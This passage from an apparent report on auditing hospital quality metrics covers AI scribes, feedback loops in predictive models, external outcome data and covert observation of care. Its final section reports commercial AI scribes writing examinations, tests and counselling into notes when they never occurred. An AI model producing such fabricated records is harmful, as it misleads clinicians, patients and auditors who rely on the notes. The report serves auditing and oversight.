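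One tool's advice can also contaminate another tool's labels. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warned of kidney injury and trained a separate model to predict death. The training data contained 404 deaths linked to kidney injury. When 5% of the correct kidney warnings worked, 18 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and when half worked, 185 disappeared. An auditor evaluating one tool therefore needs to know which others were running.

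Both studies are simulations, so neither shows how quickly a real hospital's data would degrade. As a remedy, *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes leaving some patients without a risk score, so that the score doesn't influence their outcomes. If this group is too small, the model will be inaccurate, but enlarging it denies more patients the benefit of a score. The hospital must set the group aside deliberately, because patients who received a score but no treatment are not a fair substitute. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomise whole wards or hospitals, and models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment.

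Better accuracy is not always a remedy. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests models that account for their own prediction when forecasting the outcome. This can greatly raise accuracy, but a model that maximises accuracy may then prescribe too much or too little care. For example, if withholding treatment makes death certain, a forecast of death becomes very accurate.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. A timely order for palliative care removes the patient from SEP-1, so a model that overestimates the risk of death could also raise reported compliance, even if every chart is accurate. For most hospitals, the cheapest protection is a staggered rollout in which wards still waiting for the tool serve as a temporary holdout. Hospitals should also record which alerts staff acted on.

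Generative tools have created a newer version of the problem, in which models learn from notes that earlier models wrote. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output. After four rounds on radiology reports, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. On eye-clinic notes, terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5% while the vocabulary more than tripled, so a hospital that monitored vocabulary would have thought the notes were getting richer.

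This test was deliberately extreme. It used small language models, and real hospitals mix human and AI text. He et al. found that adding real data and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety. Doing this depends on knowing which notes people wrote, which is another reason to label text and keep human-written notes from before the hospital began using the AI scribe.

### The signature as a loophole

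An AI tool without write permission can still effectively write to the record when a clinician accepts its draft. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for checking every note before it enters the record. This establishes who is accountable for a mistake but does little to help find one, especially as people tend to over-trust automated output.

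Hospitals can at least measure how much the AI scribe writes. If the system saves each draft, an auditor can compare it with the signed note, field by field. If doctors leave the sentence that sets the sepsis start time unchanged in 95% of notes, the scribe is in effect setting the start time. But the auditor can't tell from this comparison whether doctors are signing carelessly or the drafts are good, since doctors have no reason to edit a correct sentence.

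The hospital could get better evidence by switching off drafting of that one sentence in a randomly chosen half of its shifts and comparing the recorded start times. If the times are twelve minutes later when the scribe drafts the sentence, but patients get antibiotics equally soon after arrival, the scribe is probably changing the recorded time. The later time might still be more accurate.

For the few fields that decide a score, the doctor could also enter her own answer before any draft appears, such as when she first suspected infection or whether she re-examined the patient. A prompt can still influence what she types. Entering answers first also takes a little time from every visit and is untested as a defence against gaming, so it makes sense only for fields with a lot at stake.

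### Should hospitals keep the recordings?

None of these methods shows whether the draft matched what people said. To check that, an auditor needs the recording, which may no longer exist. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in its briefing *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026) that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which may limit how far providers can assess the tools independently. GAO also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. Meanwhile, in surveys GAO cites, the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

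Some vendors delete audio immediately and others keep it for about 90 days, while transcripts are kept for anywhere from seven days to forever, according to the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that develops standards for medical AI. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot keeps them for up to 90. Hospitals can usually revise their SEP-1 answers for about four and a half months, so even 90 days is too short for an auditor who starts once the score is final.

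There are strong privacy reasons to delete the audio. A recording captures remarks that no doctor would put in a chart, including remarks about relatives who never consented. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) classes the audio as sensitive personal information, which must stay in Australia unless the patient explicitly consents to having it managed abroad. CHAI tests whether a scribe keeps storage to a minimum, so a vendor that deletes everything at once does well on privacy but leaves the auditor nothing to check.

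The English rules allow hospitals to compromise by keeping some recordings for audit. NHS England lets them delete a recording once a clinician has signed the summary, unless they need it to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. But in NHS England's suggested script, doctors promise to delete the recording after checking the notes. A hospital that keeps some recordings must change that script to avoid misleading patients.

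Keeping a small random sample seems the best balance. The auditor would have to draw it before the routine deletion date, often before anyone has coded the visit, so they couldn't rely on sepsis codes to select visits. The coding tool can also influence those codes. Blood-culture orders in the untouched copy are a better starting point.

Suppose the hypothetical group records 10,000 visits a year with such an order, including all 4,000 SEP-1 cases. It keeps every recording for 14 days, during which the auditor randomly selects 3% to save. That saves 300 recordings, about 120 of them from SEP-1 cases, and the other 9,700 are deleted on schedule. If the scribe misplaced the start of sepsis in one case in 20, there is a more than 99% chance that the 120 would include at least one such error. The saved recordings should have a fixed deletion date and be stored where neither the vendor nor the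 treating doctors can open them. A lawyer quoted by Epstein Becker Green similarly advises keeping AI system records in a repository separate from the medical record.

Consent is harder to handle in sepsis care than in a routine appointment. In England, doctors can rely on implied consent for a scribe that supports the patient's own care, provided they tell the patient and respect any objection. A feverish, confused patient may be unable to object. If nobody can speak for her and she has not objected before, staff must decide in her best interests. An audit that mainly benefits future patients is a weak reason to keep her recording. The hospital could ask her once she recovers, and delete the recording if she says no. It should publish how many patients decline, since a sample without them may be unrepresentative.

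Transcripts are less intrusive than audio but are poor evidence on their own. AI usually produces both the transcript and the note, so a word the software transcribes incorrectly will be wrong in both. Even good audio doesn't capture what happens in silence. A doctor can say "circulation reassessed" so that the scribe records it, without doing the examination, and the recording will still support the note.

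### An acceptance test for an auditor

Certification does not replace testing the installed system. In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that this certification assesses an organisation's governance and does not certify individual products or uses.

An auditor could run the following checks in a few days, using a test copy of the record system for any check that changes data. If either of the first two checks fails, the auditor should stop until the hospital fixes the problem, because the later checks rely on records that someone could have altered.

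1. **Permissions.** Using each tool's account, try to change a laboratory time, sign a note and reopen a submitted SEP-1 answer. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log.
2. **Hashes.** Change one character in a duplicate of last month's data and recalculate the chain. The result should differ from the hash held outside the hospital, and the unaltered data should match it.
3. **Labels.** Pull 20 notes from visits where the scribe certainly ran. Each should have an AI label, the model's version and a saved draft.
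4. **Start times.** Trace the sepsis start time in ten cases from the submitted answer back to the first raw entry. The hospital should be able to explain every difference.
5. **Edits.** Count the changes from fail to pass and from pass to fail. If nearly all go one way, reread a random sample of the original passes.
6. **Models.** Get the name and version of the model behind each tool and behind the audit scorer. If they share a model, have people read a sample of the cases on which they agree.
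7. **Contracts.** Read the clauses on training and retention, and export the actual settings. CHAI recommends this kind of primary evidence over a vendor's assurance.
8. **Recordings.** Choose one saved consultation at random and play it against the draft and the signed note. If the hospital has no recordings, its audit report should state that nobody can check its notes against what people said.

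## Outcome data held outside the health system

A hospital's internal controls can only protect its own records. Other organisations also hold evidence about its care. A registrar records a patient's death, a pharmacy records the drugs it dispenses, and a second hospital bills for treating a complication that the first did not record.

A recent US check on nursing homes used such data. Medicare's Care Compare website lists each home's rate of falls with major injury, which CMS calculates from assessments that the homes fill in themselves. But when an injured resident goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2026) used those bills to find falls, then checked whether the homes had reported them. It counted 42,864 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023. It matched a hospital stay to a home if the resident had left the home on the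 day of admission or the day before.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that nursing homes had failed to report about 18,400 falls with major injury, or 43% of the total. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall, so a family that chose a home for its good score may have chosen one that left falls out. Agencies that care for people in their own homes failed to report even more, 55% of falls, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*.

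Checking a nursing home's reported falls against hospital bills works well because the hospital has little stake in the home's rating, and the home can't remove a fall from those bills by leaving it out of its own paperwork. The check misses any fall that didn't lead to a hospital admission, so a home could still hide a fall by not sending the injured resident to hospital.

CMS has begun to build the same comparison into the measure. Since January 2026, it has also checked hospital and emergency records for a major injury when a home health agency reports none, according to Home Health Line. The change for nursing homes is narrower. It covers a reporting programme for skilled nursing and does not affect the long-stay falls measure, according to a notice from the trade association AHCA/NCAL, *CMS Releases Technical Specification for Updated SNF QRP Falls with Major Injury*. The Five-Star ratings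 still use the self-reported version, according to LeadingAge Minnesota, an association of care providers.

### Six outside sources

The delays and costs in this table are rough planning estimates for a group the size of the hypothetical one, and prices will vary a lot between countries.

| Source | What it can verify | Delay | Linkage and coverage problems | Yearly cost | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
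| Death registers | Whether and when a patient died, in hospital or not | Weeks to over a year | Misspelt names, deaths abroad, unreliable causes of death | Thousands of dollars | Turn away high-risk patients |
| Pharmacy dispensing | Whether a patient collected a prescribed drug | Days to months | Misses drugs given in hospital and some cash sales; collecting a drug is not taking it | Tens of thousands, mostly for data agreements | Set up automatic refills that nobody needs |
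| Other providers' claims | Falls, complications and readmissions treated elsewhere | Three to six months | Misses patients with other insurers; the other provider has its own reasons to code | Tens of thousands | Keep the patient away from the other provider |
| Laboratory instrument output | That a test ran, when, and the result | Minutes | Staff may type the collection time by hand | Tens of thousands to set up | Order fewer tests |
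| Device and dispenser sensors | When a pump ran or a cabinet released a drug | Minutes to days | Clocks disagree; a device may not know which patient it served | Tens of thousands, far more for new equipment | Use equipment that keeps no log |
| Surveys sent to patients | What patients saw, heard and remember | Months | Few people answer, and memory is imperfect | Tens of thousands | Coach answers, or choose who gets a form |

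The coverage gaps can shrink when measures draw on more records. In September 2026, CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Quality Reporting Program (QRP) Spotlights and Announcements* described a refined measure of discharge to the community that adds records from Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, to ordinary Medicare claims.

A hospital's own claims don't belong in the table, because its coding tool helps write them. They can still be useful for internal comparisons, such as comparing transfusion records with anaemia codes. Laboratory analysers and drug cabinets are borderline because they are usually inside the hospital. They count as outside sources only if the machine or its manufacturer sends the log directly to the auditor.

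### Changing the care instead of the data

Data held outside the health system, like the hospital's own data, can shift when an AI tool changes care. Even if an analyser measures every sample accurately, a patient whose doctor orders no lactate test has no abnormal lactate result and may never meet the definition of severe sepsis. A tool that discourages "unnecessary" tests could therefore improve a hospital's figures even if every log is intact. The auditor should track the number of tests as well as their results.

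A hospital can also improve a measure that counts only deaths in hospital by moving dying patients to a hospice. Using a death register to count deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen, prevents this, but it can't stop a hospital from declining the riskiest patients. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that, after death rates were published, surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who stand to gain most from surgery.

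A nurse can try to influence a patient's survey answers by mentioning at discharge that the hospital hopes for top marks, and software can send that message to every patient. The hospital may also supply the list of patients to survey. English hospital trusts still draw their own samples for the national emergency care survey, according to Picker's *2024 survey highlights problems in patients’ experiences of urgent and emergency care*. An auditor who can't draw the sample should at least compare it with the full list of visits.

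Outside data can also confirm a metric while missing the harm caused by pursuing it. Bevan and Hood describe an English hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A survey of new patients would have matched the official figure, since they were seen sooner. To reveal the harm, outside data had to cover the follow-up patients.

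### The emergency department survey gap

England once ran a large comparison between an official waiting-time figure and what patients reported. From 2000 the government aimed for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals measured their own performance, while the health service's inspectorate surveyed patients about how long their visit had lasted.

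| Period | Official figure | Patients who reported a visit within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2002/03 | 139 of 158 trusts reached 90% of patients within four hours | 69% |
| 2004/05 | 96% of patients within four hours | 77% |
| 2007/08 | 97.9% of patients within four hours | 73% |

The first two rows come from Bevan and Hood, and the third from the Healthcare Commission's *Patients praise quality of care at A&E finds healthcare watchdog* (2009), which covers a survey of just under 50,000 patients who attended in early 2008.

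In the 2002/03 row, the official figure counts the trusts that crossed a threshold, while the survey figure is a share of patients, so the difference between them is meaningless. The official count may also cover only a single week. Hansard's *Accident and emergency waiting times* (2003), from the record of the British Parliament, shows that the government assessed the 90% milestone in the week ending 30 March 2003 and that each trust's result would go into the published performance ratings.

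Hospitals knew about that week in advance. The Independent's *Hospitals hit waiting target* reports a doctors' union survey of 95 emergency consultants, in which 55% of departments met the target the week before, 85% during the week and 63% the week after. According to HSJ (2003), 72% of departments made exceptional arrangements and 16% cancelled planned operations. Munro, Mason and Nicholl received replies from 111 departments for *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*. About a third had changed nothing, and waiting times improved more in departments that took more measures. Many patients therefore probably did leave sooner that week. A survey that included patients from ordinary weeks would give a lower figure even if nobody had falsified a time.

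The 2004/05 figures are easier to compare, since both are shares of patients, and they differ by 19 points. Several innocent explanations turn out to be small when the figures in the National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) are applied to them:

- **Walk-in centres.** The official figure included minor injury units and walk-in centres, about 2.3 million of 15 million visits. Even if every one of those patients left in time, the share for major departments would still be 95.3%.
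- **Children.** The 2008 survey left out under-16s, who tend to leave quickly. If the 2004/05 survey did the same, a quarter of patients were children and 97.6% of them left in time, the adult share would be about 95.5%.
- **Who replies.** Patients aged 75 and over made up a tenth of visits, and 18% of them stayed more than four hours. If they were a fifth of those who answered, the survey figure would fall by about one and a half points.

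Together these account for less than three points of the gap. Errors in patients' recall could explain much more. The National Audit Office notes that people who wait with nothing to do overestimate the delay, and that the gap between hospital and patient figures was wider where waits were longer. Even small errors can push many visits over the four-hour threshold. If patients overestimate by 10%, everyone who left after 3 hours 38 minutes would remember a visit of over four hours. Bevan and Hood cite a study in which departures peaked at the four-hour mark, so many patients may have left in those last 22 minutes. About one patient in six would need to have left then to close the rest of the gap, which is possible but unproven.

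The other major possible explanation is that hospitals and patients timed visits differently. Some hospitals had opened observation or admissions units, and patients who moved into one stopped counting towards the target, though to them it was all one visit. Doctors often had good reasons for using these units, such as watching someone who had taken an overdose. Bevan and Hood describe a practice at the start of the visit that is harder to defend, in which hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Those patients would naturally count the wait in the ambulance.

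The hospitals' own times were also an imperfect standard. In a small sample of departments, the National Audit Office found weaknesses in how staff recorded times, including late entry.

The gap widened between 2004/05 and 2007/08, as the official share rose by two points and the survey share fell by four. Faulty memory should produce a roughly steady gap, so something else had probably changed. The Healthcare Commission offered the spread of admissions units as a possible explanation. The widening gap suggests that the official figure was becoming a worse guide to how long people spent in hospital, though it does not prove that hospitals falsified times.

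### Out of reach and still a poor measure

A death register is probably the hardest source in the table for a hospital to alter. But it is a weak test of most quality metrics, because deaths depend on many things besides the care a metric covers.

Suppose 12% of the hypothetical group's 4,000 sepsis patients die within 30 days, or 480 a year, which is close to the death rates in the San Diego trial. Suppose also that all 1,120 extra passes reflect better care, and that this care cuts those patients' risk of death from 12% to 10%. About 22 fewer patients would die. But even if care didn't change, the number of deaths could differ by up to 57 between two years by chance (the 95% range). The auditor would need roughly seven years of data on each side of the change to see the improvement. Chance has a larger effect on a single surgeon's results. For a surgeon with 100 operations a year and a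 2% death rate, one extra death raises the rate to 3%.

A death rate also needs a denominator, which may come from the hospital. If the group's coding tool adds 500 mild cases of sepsis, of whom 3% die, the rate falls from 12% to 11% even though treatment hasn't changed. Where possible, the list of patients should come from outside too, as it did in the falls study.

Claims can be independent but badly incomplete. *Postoperative Delirium in Older Adults Undergoing Noncardiac Surgery* (2025) found delirium, or the related diagnosis of encephalopathy, in the Medicare claims of 3.6% of surgical patients, whereas large trials had found delirium in 18% to 26%. An auditor who trusted the claims might wrongly conclude that a ward reporting 20% had invented most of its cases. Hospitals also have a financial incentive to code delirium as encephalopathy.

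Registries collect cases of one disease or procedure from many hospitals, so they are only as complete as the data those hospitals send. *Development of an artificial intelligence algorithm for automated detection* (2026) describes an AI tool that finds complications of heart and vessel procedures. Staff at the hospital in that study had logged complications with at best 50% accuracy. *Procedure-level data linkage to drive improvement in case ascertainment* (2025) describes how the Australian Breast Device Registry addressed missing cases. The registry linked its records to data that hospitals must report by law, found that completeness varied between hospitals, and now sends each hospital a report comparing it with its peers.

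Self-reported data can also be very good. *Validating the Data Completeness and Accuracy of the Canadian Cystic Fibrosis Registry* (2025) checked the entries for 208 patients and found that they matched the medical record in 92% to 100% of instances, depending on the item. This shows that clinics copied their charts accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the charts were correct, because a mistake in a chart would also appear in the registry.

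### Fixing the expected relation in advance

An auditor who looks through enough outside data will find something that agrees with the official figure. In the 2008 survey, 98% of patients said they had waited less than four hours for a doctor or nurse to examine them. That figure almost matches the official 97.9% but measures something different. The auditor should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the new results, ideally before the hospital installs the tool.

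1. Write down what would change for patients if the reported improvement were real.
2. Choose one outside source that would show this change. Check who draws up its list of patients.
3. Compare the source with the reported metric over past years, to learn the usual gap between them and how much it varies.
4. Record the expected direction, size and delay of the change, the range that counts as agreement, and the exact field or survey question. Lodge this with someone outside the hospital.
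5. Have a person outside the quality department pull the data on a date fixed in advance.
6. If the result falls outside the range, read charts before drawing any conclusion about gaming.

Deaths are too noisy a measure for the hypothetical group, so the auditor might use drug-cabinet logs instead. Suppose the group attributes 400 of its 1,120 extra passes to earlier antibiotics. Among its 10,000 yearly visits with a blood-culture order, the share in which a cabinet released an antibiotic within three hours of arrival should rise by about four percentage points. Chance alone would move that share by only about one point either way. The auditor could accept a rise of 2.5 to 5.5 points and start reading charts if the rise is half a point. If the sepsis alert also raises the number of culture orders from 10,000 to 13,000, the patients in the two years are no longer comparable, and the auditor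 has to adjust for that first.

The same procedure would have caught the change in the English figures. An official in 2005 could have set a rule that the survey share should stay 19 points below the official share, give or take three, although one year's gap is weak evidence for such a rule. With an official share of 97.9%, the expected survey share would have been about 79%, but patients reported 73%, which is outside the margin. A sensible next step would have been to count how many patients each hospital moved into an admissions unit shortly before the four hours ran out.

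## Unannounced observation of care

Some care, such as re-examining a septic patient's circulation, leaves no trace outside the chart, so only someone who was in the room can confirm it. But people tend to behave better when they know they are being watched (the *Hawthorne effect*), so a visible auditor sees better care than patients usually get. *Covert observation* means watching care without revealing to the people or systems involved that they are being measured.

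Most of the evidence about covert observation comes from hand hygiene. World Health Organization (WHO) guidance lists five moments when staff should wash their hands or use alcohol rub, such as before touching a patient. Each time one of these moments occurs is an "opportunity", and compliance is the share of opportunities that staff take. Hospitals usually measure compliance overtly, by sending someone to the ward to keep a tally.

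### What hidden observers found

An 800-bed hospital in Toronto had raised its official hand-hygiene compliance from 43% to 87%. Doctors still complied less than nurses, so the hospital ran a campaign aimed at them. In the summer of 2015, Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues placed two students on clinical rotations there to secretly record whether staff cleaned their hands (*Do Physicians Clean Their Hands?*, 2016). The students recorded 50.0% compliance over 1,597 opportunities, while the hospital's auditors recorded 83.7% over 3,309 in the same period.

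*Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar gap in Taipei, as did *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) in Kaohsiung. *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* (Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues, 2022) also reported one, using live video in an Israeli intensive care unit, but its overt and covert counts were from different years. The Riyadh figures cover nearly 23,000 hand hygiene opportunities at King Abdulaziz Medical City.

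| Hospital | Overt count | Covert count | Hidden observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 83.7% | 50.0% | Two students on placement |
| Taipei | 74.4% by infection-control nurses, 94.1% by ward staff | 44.1% | Nine medical students |
| Kaohsiung | 78% | 55% | Students, mostly of medicine |
| Riyadh | 87.1% | 44.9% | Trained temporary staff |
| Beer Sheva, intensive care | About 64% | About 42% | Staff watching live video |

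In Toronto, overt observation raised some groups' figures more than others', so the hospital could not rely on overt audits to decide who needed help. The auditors recorded 85.8% for nurses and 73.2% for doctors, while the students, who observed covertly, recorded 45.1% and 54.2%. Overt observation had added 41 points to the nurses' figure and 19 to the doctors', perhaps because nurses stay on one ward and learn to recognise the auditors. The hospital had aimed its campaign at only one of these two groups, though both needed it about equally. Surgery ranked first of three services in the overt audits, at 91.0%, but well below general medicine when the students observed.

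Wu and colleagues checked whether such gaps arise only because overt and covert observers watch different people. They matched 3,047 overt observations to covert ones for the same department, occupation, type of location and time of day. The gap was 22 points before matching and 24 afterwards, so differences in these factors explain almost none of it. It ranged from 11 points in intensive care to 41 in outpatient clinics. Intensive care scored less than three points higher than the ordinary wards in overt observations (80.6% and 78.1%), but 19 points higher in covert ones (69.2% and 50.3%). Subtracting 24 points from every overt score would therefore leave the ranking of departments just as misleading.

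### Differences between observers

The Hawthorne effect does not explain all of the gap. In Taipei, infection-control nurses and ward staff both observed overtly, yet their figures were 20 points apart. The ward staff were auditing their own colleagues, and Pan and colleagues suspect that peer pressure affected their figures.

Observers also differ in what they can see. The Taipei students followed doctors on their rounds, so 72% of their observations were of doctors, compared with 21% of the infection-control nurses' observations. Sterile procedures made up 2.6% of what the students saw and 14.0% of what the nurses saw. In Kaohsiung, the students earned 30 US cents for each opportunity they reported, which may have drawn them to busy periods, when compliance tends to be lower. Wu and colleagues recommend having the same people observe both overtly and covertly, which would make the comparison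 cleaner.

Electronic counters avoid part of this problem because the same device runs whether or not an auditor is present. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where a human observer and an electronic system working at the same time recorded hand hygiene compliance of 64.7% and 70.6%, respectively. With no observer present, the system recorded 40.3% over 26,421 opportunities. The unobserved period included nights, so differences between shifts may explain some of the drop, but the disagreement between the human and electronic measurements is too small to explain it.

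Such devices also show how quickly the effect appears and disappears. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, tracked both the dispensers and the auditors on two hospital units. Dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.48 for those out of sight at the same time. The rate was 1.50 in the five minutes before an auditor arrived. The rate inside patients' rooms did not change significantly.

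Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of sight, out of mind* that an auditor's presence on two transplant wards raised the use of hand-hygiene dispensers about 2.5-fold in the nearest room, and that the effect ended within an hour of the auditor leaving. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) found in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* that the effect ended even sooner. A student who watched openly on ten mornings in a German intensive care unit recorded 70% compliance. From dispenser counts on other mornings, Rahe and colleagues estimate that ordinary compliance was about 53%. The average rates they report, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 without, would imply about 47%. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit, so recorded compliance may also depend on who is watching.

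Sensors also collect far more data than people can. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* reports an average of 255 hand hygiene opportunities per quarter from human audits and 147,308 from an automated system. That volume is a good reason to prefer machines for auditing hand hygiene. But a dispenser can't detect whether a doctor listened to a patient's lungs or explained a drug's risks, and AI scribes document these parts of care.

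### Why a surprise inspection is still overt

The Joint Commission inspects US hospitals without telling them the date. This prevents the kind of preparation that English emergency departments made for their target week in 2003. But once the inspectors arrive, staff know they are being observed. Even the first few minutes may be unrepresentative, since hand-rub use in Srigley's study rose as soon as auditors appeared.

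Michael Barnett and colleagues looked for an effect of inspections on patients by comparing Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% for inspection weeks and 6.41% for the surrounding weeks.

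The interval only just excludes zero. But when the researchers reassigned the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the drop for the real dates was larger than 99.5% of the changes from random dates. Hospitals had not admitted fewer patients, and the patients were similar. Jena, a co-author, had thought the distraction of an inspection might make care worse, and called inspections "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die* (2017). Infection rates and other safety measures did not change significantly, and Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* notes that further analysis is needed to work out what staff did differently.

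If care really does improve during inspections, patients there at the time benefit, but auditors may see better care than the hospital provides during the rest of the year. The same would probably apply to AI documentation, though nobody seems to have tested this. A doctor who knows that an auditor is on the ward may read the AI scribe's draft more carefully before signing it, and the notes from that day would then make the tool look more accurate than it normally is.

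### Running a covert programme

Hidden observers need an ordinary reason to be at the bedside, which is why many of these studies used students. Students depend on teaching and references from the doctors they watch, so participation should be voluntary, and their supervisors should never learn who took part.

Observers should train away from the wards they will observe. The Toronto students practised with a hospital auditor at another site so that nobody would later connect them with auditing. They started observing only after they had agreed with the auditor on every opportunity for two days in a row. Wu and colleagues tested observers on filmed scenes and required a score of at least 80%. Their students learned a short code so that they didn't have to take notes in front of staff. In this code, "14R" meant that a doctor used hand rub between two patients, which covers the first and fourth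 WHO moments. The students were to write down the codes after no more than two or three opportunities, while they still remembered them accurately.

In Toronto, the students moved to a new service at least once a week, which reduced the risk of discovery and exposed them to more staff. They recorded no more than two observations of any one worker per day, so that one careless doctor could not dominate the result. Sessions should be short. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, from an expert task force, lists shorter observation periods among the ways to limit the Hawthorne effect, and sessions in Beer Sheva lasted roughly 10 to 30 minutes. Whoever runs the programme should draw the ward, day and hour at random, including nights and weekends, because observers who choose their own times tend to choose convenient ones.

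Random sessions work for hand hygiene because opportunities come up constantly, but sepsis is much rarer. Suppose the hypothetical group's 4,000 SEP-1 cases a year are spread evenly over five emergency departments. Each department then has about two cases a day, and an observer working random four-hour shifts would see an average of about one case begin every three shifts. Calling the observer when someone orders blood cultures would be more efficient, although the observer would miss the start of the visit. Alternatively, the observer could watch every kind of emergency patient and check whether the notes are true in general, leaving the sepsis score to other methods.

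All of this involves some deception, so the programme needs approval from an ethics board. The Toronto board approved the study, and the researchers gave staff the overall results afterwards. The Israeli unit was more open, telling staff that someone might watch them by video but not when, and it did not record the footage. Its covert figure was still more than 20 points below the overt one. Hidden observation may therefore keep much of its value when staff know that it sometimes takes place, and giving them this general notice seems a fairer default than telling them nothing. The protocol must also specify when observers have to reveal themselves, for instance if they see a nurse about to give the wrong drug.

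Feedback can reveal who the observer was. Doctors who read that three of them skipped an examination on Tuesday morning can work out which student was there. Pan and colleagues gave results to department heads each quarter and named no individuals. A sensible further rule is to withhold any figure until several observers have contributed to it. Anonymous feedback can still be useful. After the Taipei students reported poor compliance among nurses in the first quarter, they recorded significant improvement among nurses over the year, but not among doctors.

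Observers also need to stay hidden from AI tools, a problem the hand-hygiene studies did not face. An AI scribe can record an observer explaining the audit to a patient, and the hospital's software can read the observer's rota if it is in a calendar the software has access to. Observers should therefore say nothing beyond a normal introduction, and their rota should be kept off the hospital's computers.

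The direct cost of covert observation can be low. In Kaohsiung, students earned 30 cents for each of 26,941 covert observations, or about $8,100 over 15 months, not counting training and staff time. Watching whole consultations costs far more per observation.

### Comparing doctors' notes with what they did

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) observed trainee doctors in two US emergency departments between 2016 and 2018, before AI scribes were common. Observers followed the doctors into the room, made audio recordings and ticked off each examination they saw. The doctors knew they were being observed but didn't know the study's purpose. The researchers had told them it was about how they took histories and examined patients.

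The team checked two parts of the note. One was the "review of systems", which lists the body systems, such as the heart or the skin, whose symptoms the doctor has asked about. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed. Many doctors had used a stock sentence stating that all other systems were negative, which the team counted as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. Without that sentence, the recordings confirmed 54.2%.

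For the physical examination, the team counted only statements that an observer could check. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored", which implies no visible action. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 body systems with checkable statements.

Most of the unsupported entries had little clinical importance. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genital examinations (5%) and 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ear, nose and throat (82%). The doctors had mostly examined the part that hurt but also documented examining several others. US payment rules at the time rewarded longer notes, and record software made it easy to insert ready-made text.

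An auditor can copy several of the study's safeguards. Each observer scored above 97% on a video test. The people who read the notes did not see the observers' records, and ambiguous cases were decided in the doctor's favour. When two observers independently watched the same examination, they agreed 96.8% of the time. Still, the student observers may have missed subtle checks or a second visit to the bedside. The sample was also small. Twelve doctors took part, and three withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, which removed a quarter of the 240 encounters. The remaining data may make doctors' notes look more accurate than they are, because those with especially inaccurate notes had the most reason to withdraw.

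Human scribes helped with about half of these notes. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the examinations recorded in those notes and 52.8% in the rest. An auditor who can confirm only about half of the examinations in AI-drafted notes therefore can't conclude that AI caused the problem, because the figure was about the same before AI was used.

### Checking an AI scribe against the visit

Research on AI scribes has mostly compared notes with recordings. The largest set of specific errors comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and models from two developers then tried to refute each error it found. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A clinician with no other role in the study reviewed 12 of the surviving errors and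 upheld them all.

Several kinds of error involve exactly the statements that quality measures rely on:

- **Examinations.** In ten telephone consultations, two of the products turned what the patient had said into findings from a physical examination. In one, the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, and the note described the rash anyway.
- **Tests.** An ECG (a heart tracing) that reception had yet to arrange went into the note as done that day.
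- **Counselling.** A doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. The note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit.
- **Times.** A patient's pain "started yesterday", and the note gave a calendar date and a time of day.

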